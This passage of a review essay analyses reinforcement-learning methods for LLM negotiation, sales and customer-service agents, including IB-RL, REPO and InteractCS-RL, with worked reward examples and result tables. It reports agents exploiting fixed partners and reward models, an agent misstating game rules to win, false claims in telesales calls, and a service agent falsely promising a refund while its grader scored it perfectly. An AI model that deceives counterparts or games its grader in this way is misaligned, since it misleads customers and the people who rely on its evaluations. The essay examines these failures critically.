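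Subtracting the value of the alternative from every deal corrects this. The 45-point deal then earns 5, the 65-point deal earns 25, no deal earns 0 and a 39-point deal earns −1. This gives the agent an incentive to refuse deals worse than its alternative, and the penalty for accepting one equals the points it loses by doing so.

Another option is to give every deal below the floor the same large penalty. This has a strong effect on GRPO. In a group of eight attempts at one negotiation, four might end in deals worth 0.3, two in walkaways and two in deals worth 0.7. If the reward is simply the value of the deal, the advantages are −0.10 for the poor deals, −1.31 for the walkaways and +1.51 for the good deals. With a floor of 0.5 and a score of −1 for any deal below it, they become −0.94, +0.45 and +1.43. Walking away goes from the worst outcome to better than average, so the deal rate will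 probably fall at first. It can recover if the agent learns to turn the poor deals into good ones.

The fixed floor is correct only if the agent can get 0.5 elsewhere. If it can't, and the other side will never offer more than 0.45, the agent learns to turn down 0.45 and get nothing. The right floor also differs between negotiations. For the stroller bag, it was $18.75 or $25.50, depending on whether there was a second buyer.

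Tabacof and Joglekar give their sellers −0.3 for no deal, which is less than the sellers would get from any contract, so walking away is never the right choice. That suits a seller with no alternative, but Hua and colleagues argue that an agent acting for someone must be willing to refuse deals that would hurt that person's interests.

### Telling a good refusal from a lost deal

An agent is right to close fewer deals when the deals it lost were worth less than its alternative, or when risking them gained it more on the other deals than it lost. To show this, an evaluation has to score a failed negotiation at what the agent would actually get without a deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of how a user's presence affects a negotiating agent, does this by assigning each party a payout for ending without agreement.

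That payout can change which seller ranks higher. Suppose two sellers each negotiate with 100 buyers over the stroller bag. One closes 90 deals at $25, and the other closes 50 at $29. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the first seller earns an average of $5.63 per negotiation and the second earns $5.13. If the seller instead gets the $6.75 alternative after each failure, the averages are $6.30 and $8.50.

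In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues made the simulated counterpart walk away only when the agent's offer is outside the range it could accept, and more readily as the rounds run out. This makes it easy to see why a negotiation failed, but a tough offer inside the range never drives the counterpart away. People's behaviour in the earlier studies suggests this is unrealistic.

A developer can also run the same negotiations with and without a second buyer, to test whether the seller is using its alternative or has merely learned to demand high prices. If it is using the alternative, it should accept lower prices when it has only one buyer. Existing records may already provide part of the answer for the trained seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*. The software lists every open bid after each message, so the researchers could count how many failed sales ended with a bid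 above cost that the seller could still have accepted.

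## Training both negotiators at once

The seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* trained against buyers that stayed fixed, so any weakness they had remained just as easy to exploit throughout training.

*Used Car Salesbots?* describes a seller trained against a fixed buyer. In one version, the average price rose above the buyer's reservation price. The buyer kept accepting because it could not learn from its losses. If it had also been training on its own profit, a losing deal would have scored worse than walking away, and the buyer would have become less likely to accept one.

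In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this problem static-counterpart mismatch. They define it as the agent's average reward with its training partner minus its average reward with new partners. This gap varies a lot. Liu and colleagues' buyer kept its lead over GPT-5.4 when it met an unfamiliar seller. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade one Llama model also became better at persuading Mistral and Qwen models.

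A developer can make the agent less likely to exploit its simulated partner by using a tougher fixed partner or partners with varied personalities. The developer can also train the partner alongside the agent, so that it learns to stop accepting offers that exploit it.

### Drift and private conventions

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues kept one negotiator fixed during training because when both models learned, they drifted away from human language. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes this drift as a slow loss of grammar and meaning in agents tuned only to complete a task. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that unconstrained policy gradient training made wording more repetitive. Adding a reward for fluent sentences reduced the drift somewhat, but the words still lost their meanings.

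Agents can also keep writing good English but give it meanings that people don't. Suppose "I could live with one hat" becomes a signal that the speaker will accept anything. Two agents that learned together would reach a deal quickly, but a person would take the sentence literally. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) calls this pragmatic drift and considers it the most severe kind of drift.

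An experiment by Liao and colleagues may show something similar. They trained GPT-3.5 to imitate games generated by GPT-4, then had it practise against itself. Between the second and third rounds of practice, its score against its own copy fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, but its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6. Some of the drop with people could be chance, because the researchers spread 1,175 human games over many versions of the model.

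### How IB-RL works

Wang and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, train two separate Qwen3.5 models together, one for each side. IB-RL stands for isolated bilateral reinforcement learning. The two models take part in the same conversations but share nothing else in training:

- Each model has its own weights and its own reward. In Deal or No Deal, the reward is the model's own points, with a penalty for invalid actions.
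- GRPO compares each model's rewards only with that model's other rewards on the same scenario, using four attempts per scenario.
- Each update changes the probability of the model's own words, never its partner's.

Suppose four attempts at one scenario end in scores of 8–3, 6–6, 4–8 and no deal. For the 8–3 deal, the advantage is +1.18 for the model that scored 8 and −0.41 for the model that scored 3. The update makes the first model more likely to repeat its demands and the second less likely to accept them, whereas a frozen partner would have kept accepting them.

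A learning partner can also learn to give in rather than become tougher. This would have happened if its other three attempts had all failed, because the same 3 points would then have given it an advantage of +1.73.

Training can become unstable because each model's opponent keeps changing. Wang and colleagues therefore save earlier versions of both models and sometimes use them as opponents. In their telesales task, the current salesperson and customer models talk to each other 70% of the time. The current salesperson faces an earlier version of the customer 20% of the time, and the current customer faces an earlier version of the salesperson the other 10%. When a current model faces an earlier version, only the current model is trained.

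The customer model updates half as often as the salesperson model and at a tenth of the learning rate. Training also penalizes both models for moving away from their starting versions, which should limit language drift.

### More deals, and on what terms

The researchers tested the trained agents on 1,000 new Deal or No Deal scenarios against two models the agents had not trained with, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The baselines are agents of the same size (9 billion parameters) that trained against a fixed partner. "Overall" counts failed negotiations as zero.

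| Test partner | Agent | Deal rate | Agent's points per deal | Partner's points per deal (estimate) | Agent's points overall | Partner's points overall (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Baseline, trained on Qwen | 59.6% | 3.22 | 8.3 | 1.92 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek | Baseline, trained on DeepSeek | 86.4% | 6.12 | 7.3 | 5.29 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | IB-RL agent 0 | 98.4% | 5.75 | 7.6 | 5.66 | 7.5 |
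| DeepSeek | IB-RL agent 1 | 92.7% | 6.17 | 6.6 | 5.72 | 6.1 |
| GLM | Baseline, trained on Qwen | 79.4% | 3.62 | 7.8 | 2.87 | 6.2 |
| GLM | Baseline, trained on DeepSeek | 88.4% | 5.91 | 7.1 | 5.22 | 6.3 |
| GLM | IB-RL agent 0 | 94.8% | 5.87 | 7.3 | 5.56 | 6.9 |
| GLM | IB-RL agent 1 | 92.9% | 6.73 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.0 |

The paper reports the agent's own points and the joint score as a fraction of the best possible total, but not the partner's points. When the two IB-RL agents negotiated with each other, they averaged 5.61 and 8.11 points per deal, which together were 89.2% of the best total. That implies a best total of about 15.4 points, close to the 15 that Liao and colleagues give for their version of the game. The estimates in the table use 15.4.

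The paper's main result is that Agent 0 reached a deal in 98.4% of negotiations, against 86.4% for the best baseline. The baseline had an easier test because it had trained against DeepSeek itself. Agent 0 earned 0.37 points less in each of its extra deals, but the additional deals more than made up for this. DeepSeek gained even more, about 1.2 points per negotiation.

Agent 1 closed more deals than the baseline with both test partners, and its terms were at least as good, so it didn't have to ask for less to reach the extra deals.

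However, the agent with the highest deal rate didn't have the highest average score. GLM-5.2, with no special training, reached a deal with DeepSeek only 84.4% of the time but earned 7.32 points per deal. Its overall average of 6.2 points was higher than that of either IB-RL agent.

### How large the mismatch was

The baseline trained against Qwen did much worse with other partners. It averaged 6.80 points per negotiation with Qwen, but 2.87 with GLM and 1.92 with DeepSeek. The baseline trained against DeepSeek did almost as well with GLM, which it had not encountered in training, averaging 5.22 points compared with 5.29 with DeepSeek. Training against a strong fixed partner seems to have been enough to avoid the drop here, although this agent still did worse than the jointly trained ones.

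Wang and colleagues instead emphasise that the DeepSeek-trained agent reached a deal with a copy of itself only 46.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because two copies of a hard bargainer can deadlock even if each does well with other partners. The IB-RL agents also reached deals less often with their own copies (about 71%) than with each other (97.4%).

Joint training also failed to remove the mismatch for agent 1, which averaged 7.90 points per negotiation with its training partner but 6.25 with GLM and 5.72 with DeepSeek. Agent 0 had apparently become the one that conceded, as one agent did when Sunder and colleagues trained two selfish contract negotiators together. It scored no lower with the new partners than with agent 1.

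The two agents may also have developed habits that only they shared, as the researchers suggest. Two copies of the more accommodating agent 0 failed to reach a deal as often as two copies of agent 1, so clashing demands may not fully explain the failures. The 4-billion-parameter pair doesn't show the same pattern. Those agents reached a deal with each other only 51.7% of the time, less often than with either outside model, though they still closed more deals than baselines of their size.

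The researchers do not report repeating the training with different random seeds. Their significance tests cover variation between scenarios but not between training runs, and a second run could produce a different pair of agents.

### Telesales and the ablations

In the telesales task, the agent phones a simulated car buyer and asks to add them on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores both sides during training. The salesperson's reward depends mainly on the outcome, while the customer's depends on how realistically it behaves, so the customer isn't learning to protect its own interests. The two sides also don't negotiate a price, so the results can't show whether extra agreements came from worse terms.

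With GPT-5.5 playing 500 new customers, IB-RL got 89.6% of them to agree in at least one of three separate calls, against 84.6% for the best baseline. The paper also gives the shares who agreed at least twice and all three times. Together, the three shares imply that 58.9% of individual calls succeeded for IB-RL and 52.9% for the baseline.

Ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, cover only this task:

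| Training | Agreed in at least one of three calls | Calls with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Full IB-RL | 89.6% | 8.5% |
| Separate rewards, compared in one pool | 78.8% | 13.3% |
| One shared reward | 38.0% | 23.9% |
| Salesperson only, three fixed customer models | 64.2% | 8.5% |
| Imitation only | 62.8% | 2.5% |

When the two models shared a reward, they learned to raise their common score without getting better at sales. The salesperson model ended up far worse than it had been after imitation alone.

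Pooling the rewards distorts the advantages because the two sides score on different scales. Suppose two sales attempts score 0.2 and 0.4, and the customer scores 0.7 and 0.9 in the same calls. The pooled average is 0.55, so even the better sales attempt gets a negative advantage, and the worse customer attempt gets a positive one.

When Wang and colleagues removed both the older opponents and the staggered updates, the salesperson's reward collapsed after about 25 updates and its messages turned into repetitive templates. They removed the two together, so it's unclear which one prevents the collapse.

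Training the salesperson against three fixed customer models barely improved on imitation. TRIP had benefited from varied practice partners, but a single language model played all of its partners. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the salesperson learned from one customer model interfered with what it learned from the others.

Chawla and colleagues halved walkaways with a partner that was selfish but fixed, so some of IB-RL's advantage may come from having a tougher partner rather than from that partner's learning. Training a new agent against a frozen copy of a finished IB-RL partner would help test this, but that experiment is missing.

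### Joint training that made agents greedier

*Used Car Salesbots?* also trained buyer and seller together, but with one set of weights playing both roles. After training, the two sides reached fewer deals than untrained copies did, prices mostly favoured the seller, and up to 14% of the available surplus was lost. The messages stayed bland while the offers went past the other side's limit, so the poor results came from pricing rather than language drift.

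This only partly contradicts IB-RL, whose agents also did poorly when negotiating with copies of themselves. The shared weights may also have affected the result, as they may have for Bergemann and colleagues' 14B buyer. When the buyer knew both limits, training it alone against a fixed seller lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus. The jointly trained buyer lowered it by less than 5% against an untrained seller.

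Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that agents trained together on their own rewards became greedy in all three games tested. In one game, two players exchange messages and then each propose how many of ten coins to take. In each round, the coins are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. The agents told each other their true values but still claimed all the coins. When both players claim everything, they split the coins evenly and average 27.5 points per round. They could average 50 by always giving the coins to whoever values them more.

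The games' rules probably explain much of the difference from IB-RL. Excessive demands in Deal or No Deal can leave both sides with zero, so each agent has a reason to compromise, but in the coin game a player who claims everything always gets something.

Training both agents on their combined score raised the average to 49.9, but those agents earned only 17.5 against a greedy opponent, which earned 50.6. Piche and colleagues got better protection from a method called Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the usual advantage:

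own advantage now + c × (other side's advantage now) × (own recent advantages)

The constant c sets the strength of the extra term, which favours actions that help the other side when the agent has been doing well and actions that hurt the other side when the agent has been doing badly. The result resembles tit-for-tat. These agents averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy agents, which earned 30.0.

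The researchers then trained new agents against frozen opponents. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the new agent learned to exploit its opponent, sometimes by misstating the rules about which player valued the coins more. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate. A partner can therefore resist exploitation without further learning if its fixed policy already punishes greed. Practice with older opponents wasn't enough to produce this behaviour, since every run that used it without the extra term became greedy. Two of the eight full runs also became greedy.

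Joint training can also stall. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, had one model play both sides of negotiation games, with a reward of +1 for finishing ahead, −1 for finishing behind and 0 for a draw. With existing methods, nearly every game soon ended the same way, so the advantage estimates used in training shrank towards zero. The model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 fell while its training reward rose.

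Their remedy detects when results become uniform, then raises the reward baseline for the common result and lowers it for rare ones. Suppose all games end in draws, and past average rewards ranged from −0.3 to 0.3. At full strength, the remedy gives a draw an advantage of −0.3 and a rare win +1.3, which pushes the model to try something new. In the resource-trading game, this raised the smaller model's average win rate against three outside models from 20.7%, the best earlier result, to 32.4%. But the reward depends only on who finishes ahead, so a deal that helps both sides equally earns no more than a failed negotiation. Liao and colleagues had tried a similar zero-sum reward in Deal or No Deal, and even their best models routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

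### No people on the other side

No humans negotiated with the IB-RL agents. Two annotators read 200 of the telesales conversations to check whether the simulated customer had really agreed, and each annotator's judgement matched the recorded result 92% of the time. This validates the scoring, but doesn't show that the simulated customer behaves like a real one.

The test partners in Deal or No Deal may also be unusually willing to settle. The training prompt includes instructions to treat a moderate score as better than no deal and to compromise when progress stalls, and the test models apparently received the same instructions. People in the earlier studies, however, often preferred a score of zero to giving in. Liao and colleagues' agents reached agreement with copies of themselves 96.4% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than with people, although some failures with people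 came from human mistakes, such as not reading long messages to the end.

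## Agents trained for sales and customer service

Fliggy, Alibaba's travel-booking platform, has tried its trained negotiator on real hotels. The agent asks a hotel manager to lower a room's price so that more travellers book it. Fliggy wants the lower price, but it will also need the hotel's cooperation later, so annoying the manager could lose it future deals as well as this one.

In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call their training method reward-enhanced policy optimization (REPO). The same team's newer version of the paper (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the test with hotels.

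### Three rewards for one reply

Fliggy's written procedure already limits how hard the agent can push. Suppose the target price is 100 yuan and the highest acceptable price is 120. If the manager offers 90, the agent accepts at once. If the manager offers 110, the agent tries to get 100, then settles for 110. If the manager won't go below 130, the agent tries at most twice to persuade the manager, then ends the call.

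In training, the agent writes a reply to an existing conversation and gets a score for it. Apparently no simulated hotel answers, so the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone agrees to a price. It comes from three sources:

- A preference model learns from pairs of replies in which experts, including Fliggy's human negotiators, marked the better one.
- A language-model judge scores persuasion, tact and adherence to the procedure.
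- Fixed rules catch faults such as leaked private reasoning, mixed languages and repeated phrases.

Zhuang and colleagues also say that the rules check prices and prohibited promises, but in their list of specific problems, the judge and the preference model do most of that checking.

In one training pair, a manager has just refused 140 yuan, and both replies propose 152. The preferred reply acknowledges the manager's concern and mentions that nearby hotels are cutting prices, while the other only asks whether 152 would be all right. Because the price is the same in both, the agent can learn from this pair how to present an offer, but not what price to propose.

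Agents could exploit the preference model when it was used alone. Its examples contain so much haggling that an agent trained on it may keep negotiating after the manager has agreed. The agent may also try too hard to please, promising to call back or to resolve unrelated complaints. The judge deducts points for both.

REPO combines the three scores by multiplication:

total reward = preference score × (1 + adjustment / 100)

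The adjustment is the sum of the judge's and the rules' scores, limited to the range −100 to 100, so it can reduce the preference score to zero or double it. A reply with a preference score of 4 and an adjustment of −50 ends up with 2, which is still higher than a reply with a preference score of 1.5 and no adjustment. A persuasive reply can therefore break a rule and still score higher than a compliant one, unless the deduction is close to the full 100.

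The printed formula also gives the wrong result when the preference score is negative. A score of −2 with an adjustment of +50 becomes −3, so praise from the judge lowers the reward. Zhuang and colleagues describe the opposite effect, which would require adding half the score's absolute value, giving −1. The mistake may be only in the paper and not in the code.

### More hotels agreed, at unknown prices

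A negotiation expert, a linguist and a computer scientist rated replies in 30 real conversations and in 45 chosen because an earlier model had handled them badly. The table compares REPO with other ways of training the same model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on the preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

| Training | Average rating (1–5) | Conversations with an excellent reply | Bad cases fixed | Fixed with no remaining problem |
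|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 13.3% | – | – |
| DPO | 3.80 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| PPO | 3.33 | 10.0% | 86.7% | 33.3% |
| GRPO | 4.30 | 43.3% | 71.1% | 44.4% |
| REPO | 4.63 | 66.7% | 93.3% | 75.6% |

REPO modifies PPO, and plain PPO left the model slightly worse than no training. That fits the claim that using a single reward was the weakness. But GRPO did far better than PPO, so the algorithm matters too. REPO's lead over GRPO in excellent replies, 20 conversations to 13, could be chance. Its lead in clean fixes, 34 to 20, is less likely to be.

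The test with hotels measured outcomes rather than experts' opinions of the replies. Fliggy compared REPO with its existing system, which recognises the manager's intent, over 9,653 real conversations. Zeng and colleagues report that the response rate rose from 46.72% to 58.86% and the task success rate from 19.32% to 25.26%. With so many conversations, chance can't explain either rise.

If a hotel has to respond before it can agree, the old system succeeded with 41% of the hotels that responded and REPO with 43%. Nearly all the extra deals would then come from getting more managers to respond, with little change in how often the agent persuaded those who did. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the three rewards from that of replacing the old system with a large language model.

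The agent's instructions define success as a price no higher than the acceptable one, so the extra deals probably weren't made at prices Fliggy would have refused. But the researchers report no final prices, so readers can't calculate the expected benefit. They also report no survey of the hotels and no figures on whether the hotels kept working with Fliggy. The response rate is the closest thing to evidence about Fliggy's relationship with the hotels, and it covers only the conversation itself.

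### A weighted sum or a limit

A company with two goals can add them together with fixed weights, or set a limit on one and pursue the other within that limit. The two approaches can produce the same agent in training but different results once the market changes.

In the earlier worked example, the buyer values the item at $100 and sellers' reservation prices are spread evenly between $20 and $80. Suppose the company wants to close at least 80% of deals. A bonus of $16 per deal raises the buyer's best offer from $60 to $68, which closes exactly 80%. Then every seller's reservation price rises by $10, and the company retrains the buyer with either the same bonus or the same 80% minimum.

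| Reward | Sellers | Offer | Deal rate | Buyer's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 bonus | Original | $68 | 80% | $25.60 |
| At least 80% deals | Original | $68 | 80% | $25.60 |
| $16 bonus | $10 higher | $73 | 72% | $19.35 |
| At least 80% deals | $10 higher | $78 | 80% | $17.60 |

(The expected benefit leaves out the bonus, which exists only in training.)

The bonus puts a fixed value on each extra deal but lets the deal rate fall, so it suits a company that knows a deal is worth $16 to it. A company that has promised to close 80% of deals is better served by the limit, which holds the deal rate fixed whatever the cost, now equivalent to a bonus of $26 per deal. A limit set too high can be expensive, since closing every deal with the costlier sellers would mean offering $90 and keeping only $10.

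### Limiting what a service agent gives away

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Its method, InteractCS-RL, trains agents to handle complaints about food deliveries. The agent can't give refunds, but it can talk to the customer and issue at most one voucher per conversation. The aim is to satisfy customers while giving vouchers in no more than 30% of conversations.

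The simulated customers combine 43 personality profiles, drawn from anonymised service logs, with four kinds of demand. Some customers only want the company to acknowledge the problem, and others insist on a full refund. Each update works as follows:

1. The agent has four conversations from the same starting point, as in GRPO.
2. The simulated customer rates its satisfaction at the end, and every message the agent wrote gets credit for that rating.
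3. A judge model scores each message 0, 0.5 or 1 on several principles, such as gathering the facts before offering compensation.
4. The program subtracts a penalty, λ, from any message that issues a voucher.
5. The program rescales the resulting rewards and updates the agent's weights, much as in GRPO.
6. The program compares the voucher rate with the limit and adjusts λ for the next update.

The reward for a message before rescaling is therefore:

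reward = satisfaction + judge's score − λ × (1 if it issues a voucher, otherwise 0)

This is still a weighted sum. The limit enters through λ, which the program changes during training:

new λ = λ + K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of every e so far) + K₃ × (change in e)

Here e is the voucher rate minus 0.30, and the three constants set how strongly λ reacts. The program keeps λ between 0 and 5. This is a PID controller, which engineers also use to hold a temperature or speed steady.

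Suppose λ starts at 0, K₁ is 0.2, K₂ is 0.07 and K₃ is 0. If the agent gives vouchers in 50% of conversations, e is 0.20 and λ rises to 0.054. If the rate then falls to 40%, λ rises to 0.095. If the rate falls again to 25%, the agent is within its limit, but λ still rises to about 0.103 because the sum includes the earlier overspending. If the rate stays low, the sum shrinks and λ eventually falls.

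The penalty applies only to the message in which the agent issues the voucher. In one of the published conversations, the agent offers a voucher in one message and issues it in the next, so the offer incurs no penalty.

### Happier simulated customers, fewer vouchers

The researchers tested each agent three times on 80 simulated customers. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customers, whereas a Qwen model had played them in training. These are the results with the harder group of customers, most of whom wanted a full refund:

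| Agent | Satisfaction (1–5) | Finish rate | Voucher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.96 | 89.6% | 76.7% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 1.88 | 76.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, imitation | 2.15 | 99.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, InteractCS-RL | 3.05 | 100% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, imitation | 2.00 | 94.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, InteractCS-RL | 2.74 | 100% | 30.8% |

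The finish rate counts conversations in which the agent used the required format and obeyed rules such as the one-voucher maximum, whether or not it resolved the complaint.

The trained 14B agent satisfied customers most and gave away least. LongCat-Flash, Meituan's own large model, gave a voucher in almost every conversation but averaged only 2.18 for satisfaction, probably because a voucher doesn't help someone who wants a refund. The large models' overspending is a weak basis for comparison, though, because the agent instructions that Gao and colleagues publish call for a balance between satisfaction and cost but don't include the 30% figure.

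The best evidence on task success comes from τ²-bench, a set of simulated service tasks, such as returning goods, that the agents were not trained on. The 14B agent completed 47.4% of retail tasks, 28.0% of airline tasks and 24.6% of telecom tasks. The imitation-trained version completed 43.9%, 20.0% and 20.2%. These tests had no voucher limit.

In a plain-language summary of *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, the researchers describe their method as strictly enforcing a budget. The 7B agent's voucher rate was slightly over the limit with the harder customers and 34.6% with the easier ones. λ has no effect after training, and an agent that sees one conversation at a time can't know how many vouchers it has issued that day. A company with a fixed budget would need software that tracks the money spent and refuses further vouchers when the budget runs out. Tracking the voucher rate wouldn't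 be enough, because it counts small and large vouchers equally.

Gao and colleagues also trained the 7B agent with other penalties:

| Penalty for a voucher | Satisfaction | Voucher rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Adjusted by the PID controller | 2.74 | 30.8% |

They conclude that a fixed penalty is too inflexible, but the result shows only that this penalty was too high. A smaller one might have given about 30%, just as the $16 bonus gave 80% in the worked example. The controller's real advantage is that nobody has to search for the right number.

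The agent trained without a penalty satisfied customers less than the limited agent, even though it could have done everything the limited agent did and given more vouchers. The penalty may have led the limited agent to learn better ways of calming people down, or the two training runs may simply have turned out differently. The published margins of error cover repeated tests, not repeated training runs, so they don't show which explanation is right.

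Meituan's researchers ran the evaluation with language models playing the customers and grading the conversations. They acknowledge that real customers may behave in ways a simulator does not reproduce.

One published conversation shows how the grading can fail. A customer refuses to send a photo and demands a refund, and the trained 7B agent replies, "I will initiate the refund process immediately." The agent cannot initiate refunds, and its instructions forbid promising them. The grading model still gave the conversation 12 out of 12 for logic, under criteria that explicitly penalise refund promises. The researchers present the conversation as an example of firm adherence to policy. Like the cologne buyer's false claim about its limit, the promise brought the agent no penalty. The simulated customer rates the conversation when it ends, before a real customer would notice that no refund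 had arrived.

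## What the cases share and why their results differ

Most of the trained negotiators got better terms, but some closed more deals than before and others closed fewer. The table lists each agent's reward, practice partner and results, with arrows pointing from the results before reinforcement learning to those after it. Where a study tested several counterparts, the table shows results against the one least like the practice partner. It also includes a row for Liu and colleagues' training seller.

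| Agent | Reward for no deal | Penalty for violations | Practised on | Tested on | Deal rate | Gain per deal | Average gain, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues, 2017 | 0 | | Imitator | People | 76.5% → 67.3% | 6.2 → 6.4 | 4.7 → 4.3 |
| He and colleagues, 2018 (dialogue acts, utility) | −1 | | Imitator | People | 84% → 22% | 0.06 → 1.00 | −0.11 → −0.56 |
| Chawla and colleagues, 2023 (selfish) | 0 | | Imitator → selfish agent | People | 80.2% → 90.3% | 6.96 → 6.54 | 5.58 → 5.90 |
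| PPDPP, 2023 | 0 or −1 | | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 66.5% → 61.2% | 0.34 → 0.55 | 0.23 → 0.34 |
| TRIP, 2024 | −1 | | 40 simulated sellers | 300 simulated sellers | 44.4% → 68.9% | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.22 → 0.41 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 0 | −1 | Untrained Qwen3 | Untrained Qwen3 | 73.4% → 92.0% | 0.24 → 0.84 | 0.01 → 0.77 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 0 | −1 | Untrained Qwen3 | GPT-5.4 | 60.5% → 75.0% | | −0.27 → 0.41 |
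| Bergemann and colleagues, 2026 (8B buyer) | 0 | Format and consistency only | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini | 79.3% → 69.5% | 0.36 → 0.12 | 0.29 → 0.08 |
| Bergemann and colleagues, 2026 (14B seller) | 0 | Format and consistency only | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini | 41.0% → 95.5% | 0.61 → 0.38 | 0.25 → 0.36 |
| *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, 2026 | 0 | −1 | Three trained buyers | Five trained buyers | 73.7% → 70.7% | 0.19 → 0.77 | 0.06 → 0.54 |
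| Wang and colleagues, 2026 (IB-RL) | 0 | Yes, size not given | Each other | GLM-5.2 | | | |
| Zhuang and colleagues, 2025 (Fliggy) | | Deductions by judge and rules | Existing conversations | Hotel managers | 19.3% → 25.3% | | |

Three rows use a baseline other than the model before training. The 2023 row compares two practice partners, TRIP's compares the planner with plain GPT-3.5, and Fliggy's compares the new agent with an older system. Wang and colleagues give no results for their models before training, so those cells are empty. The cell for gain per deal against GPT-5.4 is also empty because the published figure contains an error. Units differ between rows, and some averages include penalties.

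In 2017 and 2018, practising on an imitator lowered agents' average scores in negotiations with people. Yarats and Lewis's more carefully tuned agent scored higher, so the drop isn't inevitable. Average scores against simulated counterparts usually rose, even where the deal rate fell.

The starting deal rate also seems to matter. The agents with the lowest starting rates all ended with higher ones, while most that started above 65% ended lower. But these studies differ in so many other ways that I wouldn't rely much on this pattern.

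### Two studies that score no deal at zero

Both April 2026 studies score a failed negotiation at zero, so the score for failure can't explain why Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to demand more while Bergemann and colleagues' models came to accept worse prices than they had learned to get by imitation.

Liu and colleagues' buyer moved a long way from its untrained starting point, while Bergemann and colleagues' models finished two stages of training almost exactly where they had started. Across their two model sizes, two roles and two opponents, every final deal rate is within 3 points of the untrained model's, and the surplus share is within about 2 points in seven of the eight comparisons.

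The buyer's earlier weakness on cheap items also returned. Against o3-mini, the untrained 14B buyer's surplus share was 22 points lower on the cheapest fifth of items than on the most expensive fifth. Imitation narrowed the gap to 9 points, but after reinforcement learning it was 22 again.

A reward that favours closing could raise the deal rate, but it would be odd for the effect to stop at the old level for both model sizes and both roles. The same results would appear if the second stage had lost the imitation training early, or never loaded it, and then changed little. The published figures can't confirm this, but testing the models at step 0 of reinforcement learning could, because the results should match those after imitation.

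Bergemann and colleagues' explanation is that their reward gives sensible refusals and losing deals the same score. This may account for the 8B seller's bad sales, but it can't explain why prices also got worse on good deals.

GPT-4.1 was a beatable seller. In the tournament of untrained models, o3 as a buyer took 55.5% of the surplus from GPT-4.1 and closed 98.3% of deals, for an expected share of about 55%. After reinforcement learning, the 8B buyer averaged 14% against the same seller, so better play would have earned it far more reward. GRPO can only reinforce what the agent tries. After imitation, the two buyers were already taking 41% and 45% of the surplus in their deals, so GRPO had profitable play to reinforce even if they never tried o3's tactics.

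**The penalty for drift.** Liu and colleagues had no penalty for leaving the starting policy. Bergemann and colleagues' penalty should have kept their models close to the imitation-trained versions, which were the tougher ones, so it points the wrong way. (Their printed formula uses one symbol for both the imitation-trained reference and the policy that generated the dialogues, which leaves some doubt about what the penalty protected.)

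**The starting policy.** Only the 14B seller refused so many deals after imitation that closing more of them on worse terms paid off.

Points for format and consistency can mask differences in price. Suppose four of eight attempts close at a surplus share of 0.2 and four at 0.4, all with full marks for the rest. The advantages are −1 for the poorer deals and +1 for the better ones. If one of the poorer attempts instead exceeds the context limit and its whole reward is set to zero, the other three poorer deals get +0.19 and the better ones +0.51. The gap shrinks from 2 to about 0.3, and the update reinforces all seven finished dialogues, whatever their price.

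About 3% of negotiations overflowed in this way early in training. If they were spread evenly, nearly a quarter of groups would have contained one. Bergemann and colleagues took care that an overflowing negotiation would have almost no effect on the weights, but that doesn't protect the other seven in its group. They also describe a reward of zero as close to the group's average, although a negotiation without mistakes scores at least 1.5.

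**Length of training.** Liu and colleagues trained their buyer on about 30,700 negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues allowed up to 200 steps but describe training only as far as step 58, which is about 7,400 dialogues if their listed batch size of 128 counts dialogues. Liu and colleagues' buyer had completed that many negotiations by update 15, in the middle of its deadlock phase. Bergemann and colleagues also used learning rates 10 to 15 times lower.

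A model trained only briefly can appear to have learned just to close deals. The seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* closed more deals until update 30, but at poor prices, and its prices improved only after that. Short training would explain why Bergemann and colleagues' models failed to improve, but not why they lost what they had learned from imitation.

So the no-deal score, losing deals, the opponent and the drift penalty are unlikely to be the main cause. The data can't separate the effects of the format rewards, the shorter and slower training, and a possible fault in the handover between stages. The studies also used different models, roles and round limits. A useful next experiment would start from the untrained 14B model and reward only surplus, which would remove the format rewards and the handover. If that model still learned nothing, I would suspect the length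 of training or the learning rate.

### Why the scores can't be pooled

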